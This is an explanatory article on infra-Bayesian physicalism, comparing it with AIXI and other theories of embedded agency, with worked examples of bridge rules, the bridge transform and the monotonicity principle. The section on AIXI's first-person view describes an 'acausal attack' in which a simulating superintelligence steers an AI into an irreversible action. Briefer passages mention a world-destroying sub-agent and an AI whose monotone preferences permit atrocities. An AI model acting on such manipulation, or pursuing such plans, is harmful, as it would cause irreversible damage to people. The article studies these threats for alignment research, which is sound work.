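# Infra-Bayesian physicalism compared with other theories of embedded agency

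## The problem of an agent inside the world it reasons about

Infra-Bayesian physicalism (IBP) is a mathematical theory of how an agent can learn about, and act in, a universe that contains the agent itself. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who work on AI alignment theory, published it in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021). An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a robot or a person. Every real agent is embedded, meaning that it is part of the world it reasons about. A robot's computer, for example, obeys the same physics as everything around it, and the world can damage that computer, copy it or switch it off. The standard model of rational choice ignores this. IBP is one of several theories that try to account for it, along with updateless decision theory, logical induction and extensions of an ideal agent called AIXI.

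### The Cartesian model and AIXI

In the standard model, an agent sends actions to an environment and receives observations from it, and the two interact in no other way. Researchers call this the Cartesian model, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares such an agent to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen, presses the buttons and does not suppose that the game is simulating him. The player's actions respond to the game, but nothing in the game can change his policy, which is the rule that picks an action for every possible history.

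AIXI, which Marcus Hutter devised, is the most fully worked-out agent of this kind. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives a slightly simplified version in one line, which is easier to read when split into two steps:

$$W(x_{1:m} \mid a_{1:m}) = \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,x_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

$$a_k^{*} = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{x_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{x_{k+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{x_m} \left( r_k + \cdots + r_m \right) W(x_{1:m} \mid a_{1:m})$$

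The agent lives for $m$ cycles, and $k$ is the present one. In each cycle $t$ it takes an action $a_t$ and receives $x_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a numerical reward $r_t$. The subscript $1{:}m$ denotes the whole sequence from the first cycle to the last. The first step assigns a total weight $W$ to each possible course of events. Each $q$ is a program that serves as a hypothesis about the environment, and $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The sum includes only programs that, given the actions, output exactly the observations and rewards in that course of events, which permanently excludes any program that contradicts what the agent has seen. Each program has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. The second step adds up the rewards from the present cycle to the last and weights the total by $W$. The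 alternating sums and maxima then work through the future in order, averaging over what the environment might send back and picking the best action at each step. The $\arg\max$ returns $a_k^{*}$, the present action with the highest resulting total.

The weights are the Solomonoff prior. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* (2018) explains them with coin flips. If the universal machine is fed a random string of bits, any particular program of length $\ell$ comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$. Suppose AIXI is in its last cycle and only two programs still fit the history, one of 10 bits and one of 12. If the shorter program is right, going left earns 1 and going right earns 0. If the longer one is right, the payoffs are reversed. The shorter program has four times the weight because it is two bits shorter, so AIXI goes left, for an expected reward of 0.8 rather than 0.2.

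AIXI is still the reference point. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, describes it as the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence. No agent earns a higher expected reward, averaged over all computable environments with Solomonoff's weights. This result is weaker than it sounds, because Hutter more or less defined AIXI as the agent that maximises that average. AIXI also can't be run, because it is only "limit-computable", meaning that a procedure can produce better and better guesses at its action but can never confirm that the current guess is final.

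### Why the laws of physics are not enough

Suppose someone gave AIXI the true laws of physics as a short program. AIXI could not use it as a hypothesis, because a hypothesis must take the agent's actions as input and output the agent's observations and rewards. The physics program takes a state of the quantum fields as input and outputs a later state. It has no input for the action $a_k$, and nothing in its output is marked as the observation $o_k$.

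Suppose the agent is a robot with a camera. Turning the physics into a usable hypothesis requires an added part that locates the robot in the universe and converts the fields around its lens into pixel values. This part must also convert motor commands into changes in the fields. Kosoy and Appel call these additions bridge rules. If the laws need $L$ bits and the bridge rules need $B$, the hypothesis has a weight of about $2^{-(L+B)}$, and Kosoy and Appel think $B$ is probably larger. In an interview with the podcast AXRP, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy called the translation from fields to camera images "something monstrous" compared with the equations that physicists admire. A preference for short programs was meant to capture the idea that the world follows simple laws, but most of the program's length may come from the bridge rules.

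In the same interview, Kosoy made the more basic complaint that the Cartesian boundary is permanent, so the model has no natural way to describe someone building the robot, someone modifying it, or the robot ceasing to work.

The search for a replacement is called naturalized induction. Induction is generalising from data, and to naturalize it is to treat the reasoner as one more natural object. Kosoy credits the name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that works on the theory of AI alignment. Rob Bensinger made the problem familiar through posts such as *Bridge Collapse* (2014). In *Naturalized Induction* (2020), the page that collects these posts, he asks for an algorithm that treats itself, its data and its conclusions as reducible to the physical things it believes in. His standard example of a method that does not do this is Solomonoff induction,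 the prediction method inside AIXI.

It is not obvious what form the answer should take. An agent could store separately what it knows of itself by introspection, its hypotheses about the universe, and a "bridging hypothesis" that connects the two. MIRI mentions this design but doubts it, remarking that babies do not seem to learn that way.

### A map of the problems

Naturalized induction is one of many difficulties. The best-known survey of them, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019), contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who is part of the world she acts in. AIXI is a good theory of agents like Alexei, but nobody has a theory of agents like Emmy.

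Alexei's game is a function that gives a definite result for each sequence of button presses, so he can compare the results and choose. Emmy has no such function, because she will take one action, and which one she takes is already a fact about the environment she is studying. Alexei can also hold the whole game in his head, together with every other game he might be playing, while Emmy is smaller than her world and cannot store even one exact model of it. Emmy can change herself, so she has to consider whether the changes preserve her goals, whereas Alexei never has to think about himself. Finally, Emmy is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her, and those parts can work against each other.

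Demski and Garrabrant sort the trouble into four problems:

- **Decision theory** asks how to compare actions when the agent is part of the world. An agent that is certain it will take a five-dollar bill instead of a ten has to divide by zero to work out what it should expect if it took the ten.
- **Embedded world-models** concerns models that fit inside the thing modelled. If a construction crew will read your map of their unfinished road and then build whatever the map does not show, every map you draw is wrong.
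- **Robust delegation** is the problem of handing one's goals to a more capable successor. An agent that designs a cleverer agent to carry on its work has to trust reasoning that it cannot itself follow.
- **Subsystem alignment** is about keeping the parts in line with the whole. An agent that wants to save the world might create a sub-agent to raise money, and the sub-agent might then propose plans that raise more money by destroying the world.

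Demski and Garrabrant regard these as four views of one problem. They describe their work as an informal survey of obstacles. It has no prior, decision rule or theorem of its own to compare with IBP's, but it can be used to check which obstacles a theory addresses. There are many to check. In MIRI's longer treatment, naturalized induction is one of seven items listed under embedded world-models alone.

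### Realizability

Realizability, another of the seven, explains more about IBP's design than the rest do. A prior is realizable if it gives the true environment a probability above zero. Game theorists say such a prior contains a grain of truth.

Over a long run, a Bayesian predicts nearly as well as its best hypothesis, even if none of its hypotheses is true. Let $\pi(h)$ be the prior probability of a hypothesis $h$, and $h(e)$ the probability that $h$ gives to the evidence $e$. Because a Bayesian averages over hypotheses, it gives the evidence a probability of at least $\pi(h) \cdot h(e)$. Its total log loss therefore exceeds that of $h$ by at most $\log 1/\pi(h)$, however long the run. Under Solomonoff's weights, this bound is about $\ell(h)$ bits, the length of the program for $h$. AIXI's total loss thus exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a constant that depends on the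 predictor, even in a world that no program describes.

According to MIRI, if an agent's prior excludes the true hypothesis, its beliefs may swing back and forth forever, its estimate of an average may be arbitrarily bad, and it may misread what causes what. The optimality results that MIRI cites for AIXI's actions, as distinct from its predictions, all assume realizability, meaning that the prior includes the true hypothesis.

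In the 2022 interview, Kosoy describes a stream of bits in which the even-numbered bits follow a rule and the odd-numbered bits behave in a way that no hypothesis captures. A Bayesian agent may then fail to learn the rule for the even bits as well. For example, suppose every bit is 1. Under hypothesis A, even bits are always 1, which is correct, but each odd bit has only a 0.1 chance of being 1. Under hypothesis B, every bit is a fair coin flip. For each pair of bits, A assigns a probability of 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 to what happened, and B assigns 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. After ten pairs, the odds have shifted in favour of B by a factor of about 9,500. The agent now treats the even bits as coin flips, although hypothesis A predicted them correctly.

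An embedded agent's hypotheses probably do not include the true one. An exact model of the world would include an exact model of the agent, which would include the model, and so on. In MIRI's phrase, "An agent can't fit inside its own head." Kosoy gave two further reasons in an earlier AXRP interview (2021). An agent told what it will do can do the opposite, so a perfect self-prediction may defeat itself if the agent can read it. An agent also has to do computations with all its hypotheses, so each of them must require less computation than the agent does. AIXI is an extreme case of the last problem. Its hypotheses are computable but AIXI is not, so, as Genewein and colleagues note, it cannot consider itself as embedded in its environment. One way to address this is to give the hypotheses access to a reflective oracle, a device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult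 it.

An agent smaller than its world might still, in one sense, have the right hypothesis about it. MIRI points out that the true physics and the exact starting state might both be short to write down, and that an agent could know both yet be unable to work out what follows from them. Bayesian theory assumes that a reasoner knows all the consequences of its beliefs, which this agent does not. Logical induction addresses this problem, while IBP lets a hypothesis leave some details unspecified.

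### Knightian uncertainty and the worst case

Economists call uncertainty that one cannot reduce to a single probability Knightian, after Frank Knight. One way to represent it is by a set of probability distributions, with no weights to say which member is likelier. Suppose all you know of a coin is that its chance of heads, $p$, lies somewhere from 0.4 to 0.7. What is a bet worth that pays 1 on heads and nothing on tails? Its expected payoff is $p$, and the worst-case rule takes the lowest value in the set:

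$$\min_{0.4 \le p \le 0.7} p = 0.4$$

A bet that pays 1 on tails has an expected payoff of $1-p$, which is lowest when $p$ is 0.7, so its value under the rule is 0.3. The values of the two bets add up to 0.7, but someone who holds both is certain to receive 1, so the value of the pair is 1. No single probability for heads could produce these three numbers.

An agent that instead averages over the set, spreading its belief evenly from 0.4 to 0.7, assigns heads a probability of 0.55. It will buy the heads bet at a price of 0.5, and if the true chance is 0.4, it will lose an average of 0.1 per bet for as long as it keeps that estimate. The worst-case agent declines at that price because it values the bet at 0.4, the minimum expected payoff guaranteed wherever $p$ lies in the set. If the true chance is 0.7, it misses an average gain of 0.2 per bet.

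Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Appel developed before IBP, is a theory of learning based on this rule. In its simplest form, each hypothesis is a convex set of distributions, meaning that any mixture of two members is also a member, and the agent has an ordinary prior over such hypotheses. One example is the hypothesis that every even bit in a stream is 1 and the odd bits may be anything. On Kosoy's account, an agent with this hypothesis in its prior can learn that the hypothesis holds and exploit it, whatever the odd bits are. The sets alone do not give a satisfactory way to update beliefs. If the agent revises each distribution separately as evidence comes in, it may abandon a plan that it rightly judged best at the outset. To avoid this, it can fix its whole policy in advance or use the more general objects that Kosoy and Appel introduced for the purpose. Their paper on IBP uses losses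 instead of rewards, so the worst case there is the highest expected loss.

The guarantee covers only worlds inside the set. Widening the set extends the guarantee to more worlds, but a useful hypothesis has to rule out some worlds. If $p$ may lie anywhere from 0 to 1, for example, the bets on heads and tails are both worth 0, and the rule gives no reason to prefer either.

Leaving part of the world unspecified does not remove the Cartesian boundary either. Kosoy and Appel say that infra-Bayesianism in its original form has the same boundary as AIXI, because its hypotheses still describe what the agent will observe if it acts in a given way. These hypotheses therefore still need bridge rules. The "physicalism" in IBP refers to the attempt to do without such rules, using an operation called the bridge transform.

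## How infra-Bayesian physicalism locates the agent in the universe

A hypothesis in IBP describes the universe from the outside, without marking any part of it as the agent. The agent knows its own source code and looks for places where the universe runs that code. If the universe runs the code on a certain input, the hypothesis predicts that the agent will observe that input. This search replaces the bridge rules that a hypothesis would otherwise have to include. The search depends on what it means for a universe to run a program, which Kosoy and Appel define using the bridge transform.

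### Programs, physics and manifest facts

Kosoy and Appel start with a finite list of programs. A computational universe $y$ is one conceivable assignment of an output to every program on the list, and $\Gamma$ is the set of all such assignments. With two programs that each return 0 or 1, $\Gamma$ has four members, and an agent that has not run the programs does not know which member is correct. Even programs that never halt get an imaginary output. Kosoy told Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, that this does no harm because the agent will never see evidence about that output.

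$\Phi$ is the set of states the physical universe could be in, where a state may be a complete history. Each hypothesis has its own $\Phi$, so one hypothesis can describe quantum fields and another tennis balls. A hypothesis $\Theta$ is a joint belief about the computational universe $y$ and the physical state $x$. The belief has to be joint because the two are connected. For example, when a computer runs a program and displays the result, the number on the screen depends on the program's output. As elsewhere in infra-Bayesianism, the belief is a convex set. Its members resemble probability distributions, but their weights may add up to less than 1. If the set contains one assignment of weights, it also contains every assignment made by lowering those weights.

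Manifest facts are the facts about outputs on which the physical state depends. IBP represents them by $\alpha$, the subset of $\Gamma$ containing every computational universe compatible with those facts. The more facts are manifest, the smaller $\alpha$ is. Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) uses the example of 7 × 9. If the answer is 63 in every member of $\alpha$, the universe runs the calculation. If the answer is 16 in one member and 42 in another, nothing physical can depend on it. In that case, nobody has typed 7 × 9 into a working calculator or laid out 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid.

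### The bridge transform

The bridge transform takes the belief $\Theta$ about pairs $(y, x)$ and returns a belief about triples $(y, \alpha, x)$, which also covers the manifest facts. An assignment $\theta$ of weights to triples belongs to the result if it meets a consistency condition and a rewriting condition. Consistency means that $\theta$ gives weight only to triples in which $y$ is a member of $\alpha$, so manifest facts are always true. The rewriting condition is

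$$\theta_s(y',x) = \sum_{\alpha \,\ni\, y'} \;\; \sum_{y\,:\,s(y)=y'} \theta(y,\alpha,x), \qquad \theta_s \in \Theta \ \text{ for every } s:\Gamma\to\Gamma$$

Here $s$ is any rule that replaces each computational universe with another one, or leaves it alone. If we apply the rule throughout $\theta$, delete the weight wherever the new universe contradicts the manifest facts, and then ignore $\alpha$, the result must be something that the original hypothesis allows. Kosoy and Appel offer the intuition that if physics does not depend on a program's output, then the output could have been different while physics stayed the same. They say that this intuition did not originally motivate the definition, which they justify mainly by its mathematical properties.

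Suppose there is one program, which outputs 0 or 1, and the only physical fact is whether a lamp is lit. The agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about the output. It believes the lamp is lit with probability 0.1 if the output is 0 and 0.8 if the output is 1.

| | Output 0 | Output 1 | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp lit | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Lamp unlit | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |

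The program is unrealized when $\alpha$ contains both outputs. The weight on "unrealized, and the lamp is lit" is at most 0.1, because the rewriting condition lets us change the output to 0 everywhere in that weight, and the hypothesis allows a lit lamp at most 0.1 when the output is 0. Changing the output to 1 gives a looser limit of 0.8. The same reasoning limits the weight on "unrealized, and the lamp is unlit" to 0.2, so the program is unrealized with probability at most 0.3.

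Kosoy and Appel proved this for any program with two possible outputs. The maximum probability that the program is unrealized is $1 - d_{TV}$, where the total variation distance $d_{TV}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. Here the distance is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, so the maximum is 0.3. For example, a lamp would reproduce both 0.1 and 0.8 if it copied the program's output 70% of the time and otherwise ignored it, lighting up on a third of those remaining occasions. The universe would certainly be running the program if the lamp always copied the output, but the agent would have no reason to think so if the lamp never depended on it.

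### The red room

In Kosoy's example, an agent wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. Its source code takes a history of observations and actions as input and returns an action, such as raising the left or right hand. The agent compares two versions of the physical universe, one in which the code returns "left" in response to a red room and one in which it returns "right". If the two versions differ, the universe runs the code on the input "red room", so the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room. The agent needs no description of its camera or location, only its own code, which a program can obtain by a standard technique called quining.

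A hypothesis may also imply that the universe runs the code on both "red room" and "green room", so that the agent exists in both. But IBP has no notion of how many copies see the same thing, so one copy with a given history counts the same as eighty. Kosoy defended this to Filan with a thought experiment. Two servers running an AI in separate rooms look like two copies, but it is much less clear how many copies there are on one computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors from cosmic rays.

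### Why one probability distribution is not enough

The lamp calculation depends on the agent having no probability for the program's output. If the hypothesis instead fixes the output at 1, the rewriting condition rules out any weight on an $\alpha$ that contains 0, because changing the output to 0 would produce something the hypothesis excludes. The output is therefore manifest, even if the lamp has nothing to do with the program. As Kosoy puts it, if you ask whether the universe is running 2 + 2, the answer is always yes. This also raises the question of whether manifest facts are objective.

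A less confident Bayesian has the same problem. Suppose the agent gives each output a probability of exactly 0.5 and believes that the lamp ignores the program. The transform still implies that the program is running, although common sense suggests that it may not be. If any part of the total weight of 1 were unrealized, we could change the output there to all 0s or to all 1s. At least one of these changes would raise an output's probability above 0.5, which contradicts the hypothesis. Kosoy says that the transform degenerates in this way on Bayesian hypotheses generally, so that more or less every program is always running. IBP therefore needs Knightian uncertainty about what programs output.

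### Values that refer to computations

An agent also needs a loss function, which measures how bad each outcome is. Kosoy and Appel define the loss on $y$ and $\alpha$, meaning on which computations the universe runs and what they output. This domain is the same for every hypothesis, whereas each hypothesis has its own space of physical states $\Phi$. If the loss were defined on physical states, an agent that wants paperclips would need a translation from quantum fields to paperclips under one hypothesis and from some other kind of state under the next. These translations would again be bridge rules.

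A selfish agent can want the universe to run the agent's code on inputs that describe a nice bath and tasty food. A paperclip maximizer can choose a theory of physics in which "paperclip" is defined, and want the universe to run simulations of that physics that contain many paperclips. Kosoy and Appel worked out a similar case in detail for patterns in Conway's Game of Life, a simulated world whose cells switch on and off by fixed rules. They left open what to do when the theory of physics that defines the agent's goal is random.

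Such an agent can care about things it never observes. In the standard model, someone else's suffering counts only if it affects the agent's own observations or rewards. In IBP, the suffering person is a computation, and the agent's loss can depend on that computation even if the agent never sees the person. Kosoy and Appel add that a user and an AI could have the same loss function even if they have different senses and possible actions.

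The approach requires accepting that a simulation of a thing is as good as the thing, so an IBP agent cannot prefer a quantum universe that simulates a classical one to a classical universe that simulates a quantum one. Kosoy told Filan that people may find this objectionable or liberating. Kosoy has since renamed the theory "formal computational realism" and says one can see it as a rejection of physicalism, since it treats a physical theory as meaningless without beliefs about computations.

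### The monotonicity principle

A more troubling consequence of the 2021 transform is that it can establish that a program is running but never that it isn't. In the lamp example, the probability that the program is unrealized can be as low as 0 and no higher than 0.3.

This follows from the rewriting condition. If we take any $\theta$ that the transform allows and shrink $\alpha$ while keeping $y$ in it, more facts become manifest. More of the rewritten universes then contradict those facts, so the condition deletes more weight. What remains is smaller than before, and $\Theta$ contains everything smaller than its members, so the transform also allows the changed $\theta$. Kosoy and Appel's intuitive reason for wanting this result is that a more detailed look at the world might always reveal small-scale features that depend on further computations.

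An agent that dislikes the program has a loss of 1 if the program runs and 0 if it does not. The worst case is always that the program runs, so the expected loss is 1 whatever the agent does to the lamp, and the dislike can never affect its decisions. An agent that likes the program has a loss of 1 if the program does not run and 0 if it does. Its worst-case expected loss is 0.3, which it can reduce by making the lamp depend more closely on the program's output. Because only the second kind of preference can affect decisions, Kosoy and Appel adopt the monotonicity principle, which requires that the loss never increase when more facts become manifest.

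For a selfish agent whose only possible experiences are a red room and a green room, the worst outcome must be seeing neither and the best must be seeing both. Death is therefore the worst thing that can happen to a selfish agent, and extra copies of it can never make things worse. In Kosoy and Appel's construction, the agent's loss is that of its best-off copy, and a copy that dies early counts as having had the worst possible continuation. If losses run from 0 to 1 and two copies live full lives with losses of 0.2 and 0.7, the agent's loss is 0.2, and it would still be 0.2 if the unhappier life were cut short. For an unselfish agent, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything, and adding a separate world full of misery can never be bad on balance.

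Most people can imagine lives worse than death, and Kosoy and Appel call the situation "odd". They offered four responses, roughly in order of plausibility:

- Only perfect physicalists must obey the principle, and humans are not perfect physicalists. Nothing in our evolution required us to be.
- Something is wrong with the formalism.
- Every death is an agent's first, so the agent can never be sure what follows. It must give some probability to an afterlife, which makes death better than the worst case.
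- We should accept the principle and its consequences.

Kosoy and Appel also argued that the principle might do little harm in practice. An AI that followed a monotone version of its user's preferences would go wrong when it had to choose between destroying everything and something even worse, but by then something else has probably gone terribly wrong. It could also go wrong by creating several separate worlds, some good and some bad. They saw little incentive for this, except when an AI serves several users and builds a world to suit each one. Alice's world might then contain atrocities against Bob. The argument is informal, and they acknowledged that they could easily have missed other failures. About a year later, Kosoy still considered the principle the strongest objection to the theory.

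### The conservative bridge transform

In April 2025, Ogren removed the principle with a "conservative" bridge transform, in a post developing mathematics that he credits to Kosoy. The transform starts with the output of the 2021 version and keeps only the maximal members, those with as few manifest facts as possible. It then adds whatever the rewriting condition requires and fills in the set to make it convex again. This amounts to assuming that a program does not run unless the hypothesis contains a reason why it must.

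With the lamp, every maximal member has an unrealized weight of exactly 0.3. An agent that dislikes the program now expects a loss of 0.7 rather than 1, and can lower that loss by making the lamp depend less on the output. The agent can therefore try to prevent a computation. A selfish agent with several copies is no longer limited to caring about the luckiest one. Ogren also describes an agent that wants to know how a person would react to something terrible but does not want anyone to experience it. This agent could use rough heuristics to narrow down the answer without running the full simulation.

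One of the post's notes describes a drawback of the conservative transform. A more precise belief may not give an equally or more precise result, whereas it always does under the 2021 transform. Suppose that there is one program, which outputs 1 or 2, and only one possible physical state. An agent that knows nothing about the output concludes that the program is not running, because the physical state cannot depend on the output. If the agent then learns that the output is 1, the output becomes manifest, and the agent concludes that the program is running. Under the vaguer belief, that conclusion was not a possibility. The 2021 transform avoids this because its result for the vaguer belief already includes the possibility that the program is running.

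Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar fix in 2021. They called it a "cheap way to escape monotonicity" and expected it to damage the agent's ability to learn. Nobody has shown whether it does, because IBP has no theory of learning with which to test this. Kosoy thinks some of the monotonicity principle will survive in such a theory anyway, since an agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that one isn't.

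### The missing learning theory

Kosoy and Appel proved that their transform always exists and that it leaves the original belief about programs and physics intact. They also proved that translating an ordinary Cartesian hypothesis into IBP does not change a selfish agent's loss under any policy, provided that nobody simulates the agent in situations it does not really face. This agreement with the standard model is good evidence that the definitions are sensible. But most of the results cover only finite sets, and the 2021 paper does not define a simplicity prior over physicalist hypotheses, although preferring simple laws of physics was much of the motivation.

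The theory has one substantial application, to quantum mechanics. Kosoy proposes that the universe measures every observable quantity at once. Each follows the usual quantum probabilities, with complete Knightian uncertainty about their correlations. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* develops this proposal with examples and theorems, but calls the framework "still somewhat tentative". Several of its proofs use the monotonicity principle, so it is an open question how much carries over to the conservative version.

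The largest gap is the absence of regret bounds, which limit how much an agent loses by not knowing the true hypothesis from the start. Without one, nothing guarantees that an IBP agent will ever learn which universe it is in. In the 2022 interview with Filan, Kosoy said that the 2021 work proved none but sketched a simple case, in which an experiment with no downside would reveal the true universe. The agent should then do as well as if it had known all along. In 2025 Ogren still called the missing link to learning theory the biggest hole in IBP. Kosoy has proposed a definition of learning in which these agents learn about mathematics by running computational experiments. Learning about physics is not possible in general, because some experiments do irreversible harm. The proposal states the bound such an agent should satisfy, but does not prove that any agent satisfies it.

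Recent progress has been on simpler problems. A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options called arms, each with an uncertain payoff. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, introduced a version in which each arm has a fixed but unknown set of distributions, and an adversary picks one from the set in every round. The regret after $T$ rounds is

$$R_T = T\,V^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]$$

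where $r_t$ is the reward in round $t$ and $V^*$ is the best expected reward per round that any arm guarantees under the true hypothesis. Kosoy's thesis proved upper bounds on this regret for certain classes of hypotheses, but did not show that a computer could achieve them in a reasonable time.

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for the special case where the constraints on outcomes are linear and the arms and outcomes each fill a ball. Its regret after $T$ rounds grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that averages 0.01 per round after 10,000 rounds and 0.001 after a million. Kosoy and Pathak first proved a weaker bound of about $T^{2/3}$, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved. They also showed that small changes, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex (a triangle or its equivalent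 in other dimensions), make the problem NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for every case is very unlikely to exist.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent, also for simple repeated choices. It had lower worst-case regret than the classical agents they compared it with. These are advances in infra-Bayesianism, and a learning theory for IBP would probably build on them. But the learner in these problems already knows which arm it is pulling and which outcome it sees, so it never has to locate itself in the world.

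## The AIXI family and the cost of a first-person view

AIXI's hypotheses describe the world from one agent's point of view. Kosoy and Appel object to four consequences of this first-person perspective and designed IBP's hypotheses to avoid them.

### Four complaints

Bridge rules make every realistic hypothesis longer, which lowers its starting weight and, in Kosoy and Appel's view, increases the data needed to learn it. They note that a rule connecting the laws of physics to a clump of dust in outer space is about as hard to write down as a rule connecting those laws to a robot's computer. A Cartesian agent therefore starts out giving about equal weight to being the dust and being the robot. An IBP agent avoids this by looking only for its own source code. Kosoy and Appel expect it to learn faster as a result, but they have not proved this.

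Suppose someone throws a towel over the robot's camera. "Every pixel is black" is a very short description of an observation, so a program needs only a few extra bits to follow the normal laws until the pixels go black and then do something else. A program with a 20-bit exception has about a millionth of the normal program's weight, but there are many possible exceptions, so AIXI would be unreasonably unsure what happens after events that look simple to it. Physically, a covered camera is a complicated arrangement of atoms with no special role in the laws. An IBP hypothesis in which physics changes when this agent sees black has to single out the agent's computations, which takes roughly as many bits as the agent's source code. Covering the camera once would refute many of AIXI's exceptions, so the objection matters most for events the agent has never experienced.

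Evolution explains how we came to exist, which counts in its favour, and anyone who accepts it can also predict that heavy use of antibiotics will breed resistant bacteria. A Cartesian agent cannot favour a theory for explaining the agent's existence, because all its hypotheses take that existence for granted. An IBP hypothesis may imply that the universe contains no copies of the agent, one copy or many. This affects how much the hypothesis influences the agent's choices, because the choice of policy makes no difference if the agent's code never runs. Suppose two hypotheses have equal prior weight, but the universe runs the code with probability 0.9 under the first and 0.1 under the second. Suppose also that each hypothesis has its own best policy, which lowers the loss by 1 only if that hypothesis is true and the code runs. Leaving Knightian uncertainty aside, the first policy is worth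 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and the second is worth 0.05, so the agent will act on the hypothesis that makes its existence likely.

A hypothesis can also predict too many copies of the agent. If the universe runs the agent's code on every possible history, every experience occurs whatever the agent decides, so the hypothesis has almost no influence on the choice of policy. Kosoy and Appel consider this a fitting penalty for a hypothesis that predicts everything. The penalty doesn't apply for some loss functions, such as one that depends only on actions, but they call such examples contrived.

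Their last complaint is about simulations. Suppose people build a superintelligent Cartesian AI called Kappa, and another superintelligence, Mu, lives in a hypothetical universe and wants to influence ours. Mu simulates Kappa's surroundings in a way that makes Kappa's observations very easy to locate in the simulation. Kappa's observations fit both the hypothesis that it is in our universe and the hypothesis that it is in Mu's, so Kappa gives more weight to the one with simpler bridge rules. If the simulation hypothesis is 500 bits shorter, it is $2^{500}$ (about $10^{150}$) times as likely. Mu can then let the simulation depart from our reality at a moment chosen to make Kappa do something irreversible that suits Mu. Kosoy and Appel call this an acausal attack because Mu has no causal contact with our universe. The attack requires Kappa to understand such universes well enough to predict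 what Mu wants.

Acausal attacks are still possible against an IBP agent, but the true hypothesis no longer needs long bridge rules, so a simulation hypothesis should not be overwhelmingly more likely. Kosoy and Appel suggest that the agent could then protect itself with a "consensus" algorithm, which acts only when the plausible hypotheses agree. This answer, like their answers about bridge rules and the towel, depends on comparing the lengths of hypotheses. IBP still lacks a simplicity prior that would make such comparisons exact, so these answers are predictions about how a finished theory would behave.

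### AIXI's reply

A defender of AIXI can reply that bridge rules add little to the agent's total loss, an objection Kosoy and Appel raise themselves. The bound on a Bayesian's total log loss implies that a 1,000-bit bridge rule adds at most about 1,000 bits, however long the agent lives. A camera can deliver more than that in one frame, so the agent might learn where it is almost at once.

They answer that good predictions do not guarantee good results. Suppose an agent must enter a password of $n$ binary digits. It gets a reward if the password is right and can try again if it is wrong. The password adds only $n$ bits to the description of the game, but the time needed to learn it grows as $2^n$. With 20 digits there are 1,048,576 passwords, and the agent needs more than half a million attempts on average. Its predictions are still excellent, because it expects each attempt to fail and nearly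 all of them do. If all passwords were equally likely at the start, its total log loss, including the loss on the successful attempt, is exactly 20 bits. The bound on prediction therefore holds even though the agent gets no reward until it finds the password.

An IBP agent would take just as long to guess a password. The game proves that a few extra bits can greatly slow an agent's learning, but bridge rules need not slow it in the same way. An agent learns almost nothing about the right password from a wrong guess, but it may learn a lot from each camera image about how the camera connects to the world. The bound is less reassuring against Mu, whose simulation predicts everything correctly until the moment of the attack, because one mistake can ruin an agent even if it makes very few.

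Solomonoff's prior is universal, meaning it gives some weight to every computable way of predicting, so a defender of AIXI might also argue that it should include whatever a selfish IBP agent believes. Kosoy and Appel reply that writing the physicalist prior in Cartesian form requires the agent's source code. An agent can be highly intelligent by the standard of Solomonoff's prior only if the shortest program for it is long. A highly intelligent Cartesian agent therefore gives physicalism very little prior weight and needs a lot of data to learn it. If the code takes a million bits, for example, the weight is around $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. AIXI has no source code to include, because no program computes it.

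Kosoy and Appel admit that the converse also holds, because translating a Cartesian hypothesis into IBP requires the agent's source code. An intelligent physicalist therefore gives very little prior weight to the possibility that it really is separate from its environment. The argument shows that the two priors differ greatly, but not that the physicalist one is better. Kosoy and Appel suggest that measuring the length of hypotheses relative to the agent's own code might make the two priors roughly equivalent for selfish agents.

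Nor is there a "physicalist AIXI", meaning a best possible agent by IBP's standards. Kosoy and Appel measure the intelligence of an agent $G$ by how rarely a policy $\pi$, drawn at random from a baseline distribution $\xi$, does at least as well:

$$g(G) = -\log_2 \Pr_{\pi \sim \xi}\left[L(\pi) \le L(G^{*})\right]$$

Here $L$ is the expected loss and $G^{*}$ is the policy that the agent's code carries out. If one random policy in 1,024 does as well, the agent's intelligence is 10 bits. The measure is not defined for uncomputable agents like AIXI. Extending it would require an agent whose policy is the best one given its own code, even though the code itself affects the loss. It is not obvious that such an agent exists. Kosoy and Appel expect that computable agents can reach any finite score.

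### Hypotheses that can contain the agent

Researchers in the AIXI tradition have tried to embed the agent while keeping the rest of the theory. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went furthest. In 2012 they presented a series of models, and in the last one the agent is just some of the bits on the tape of the machine computing the universe. Wyeth and Hutter grant that this model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

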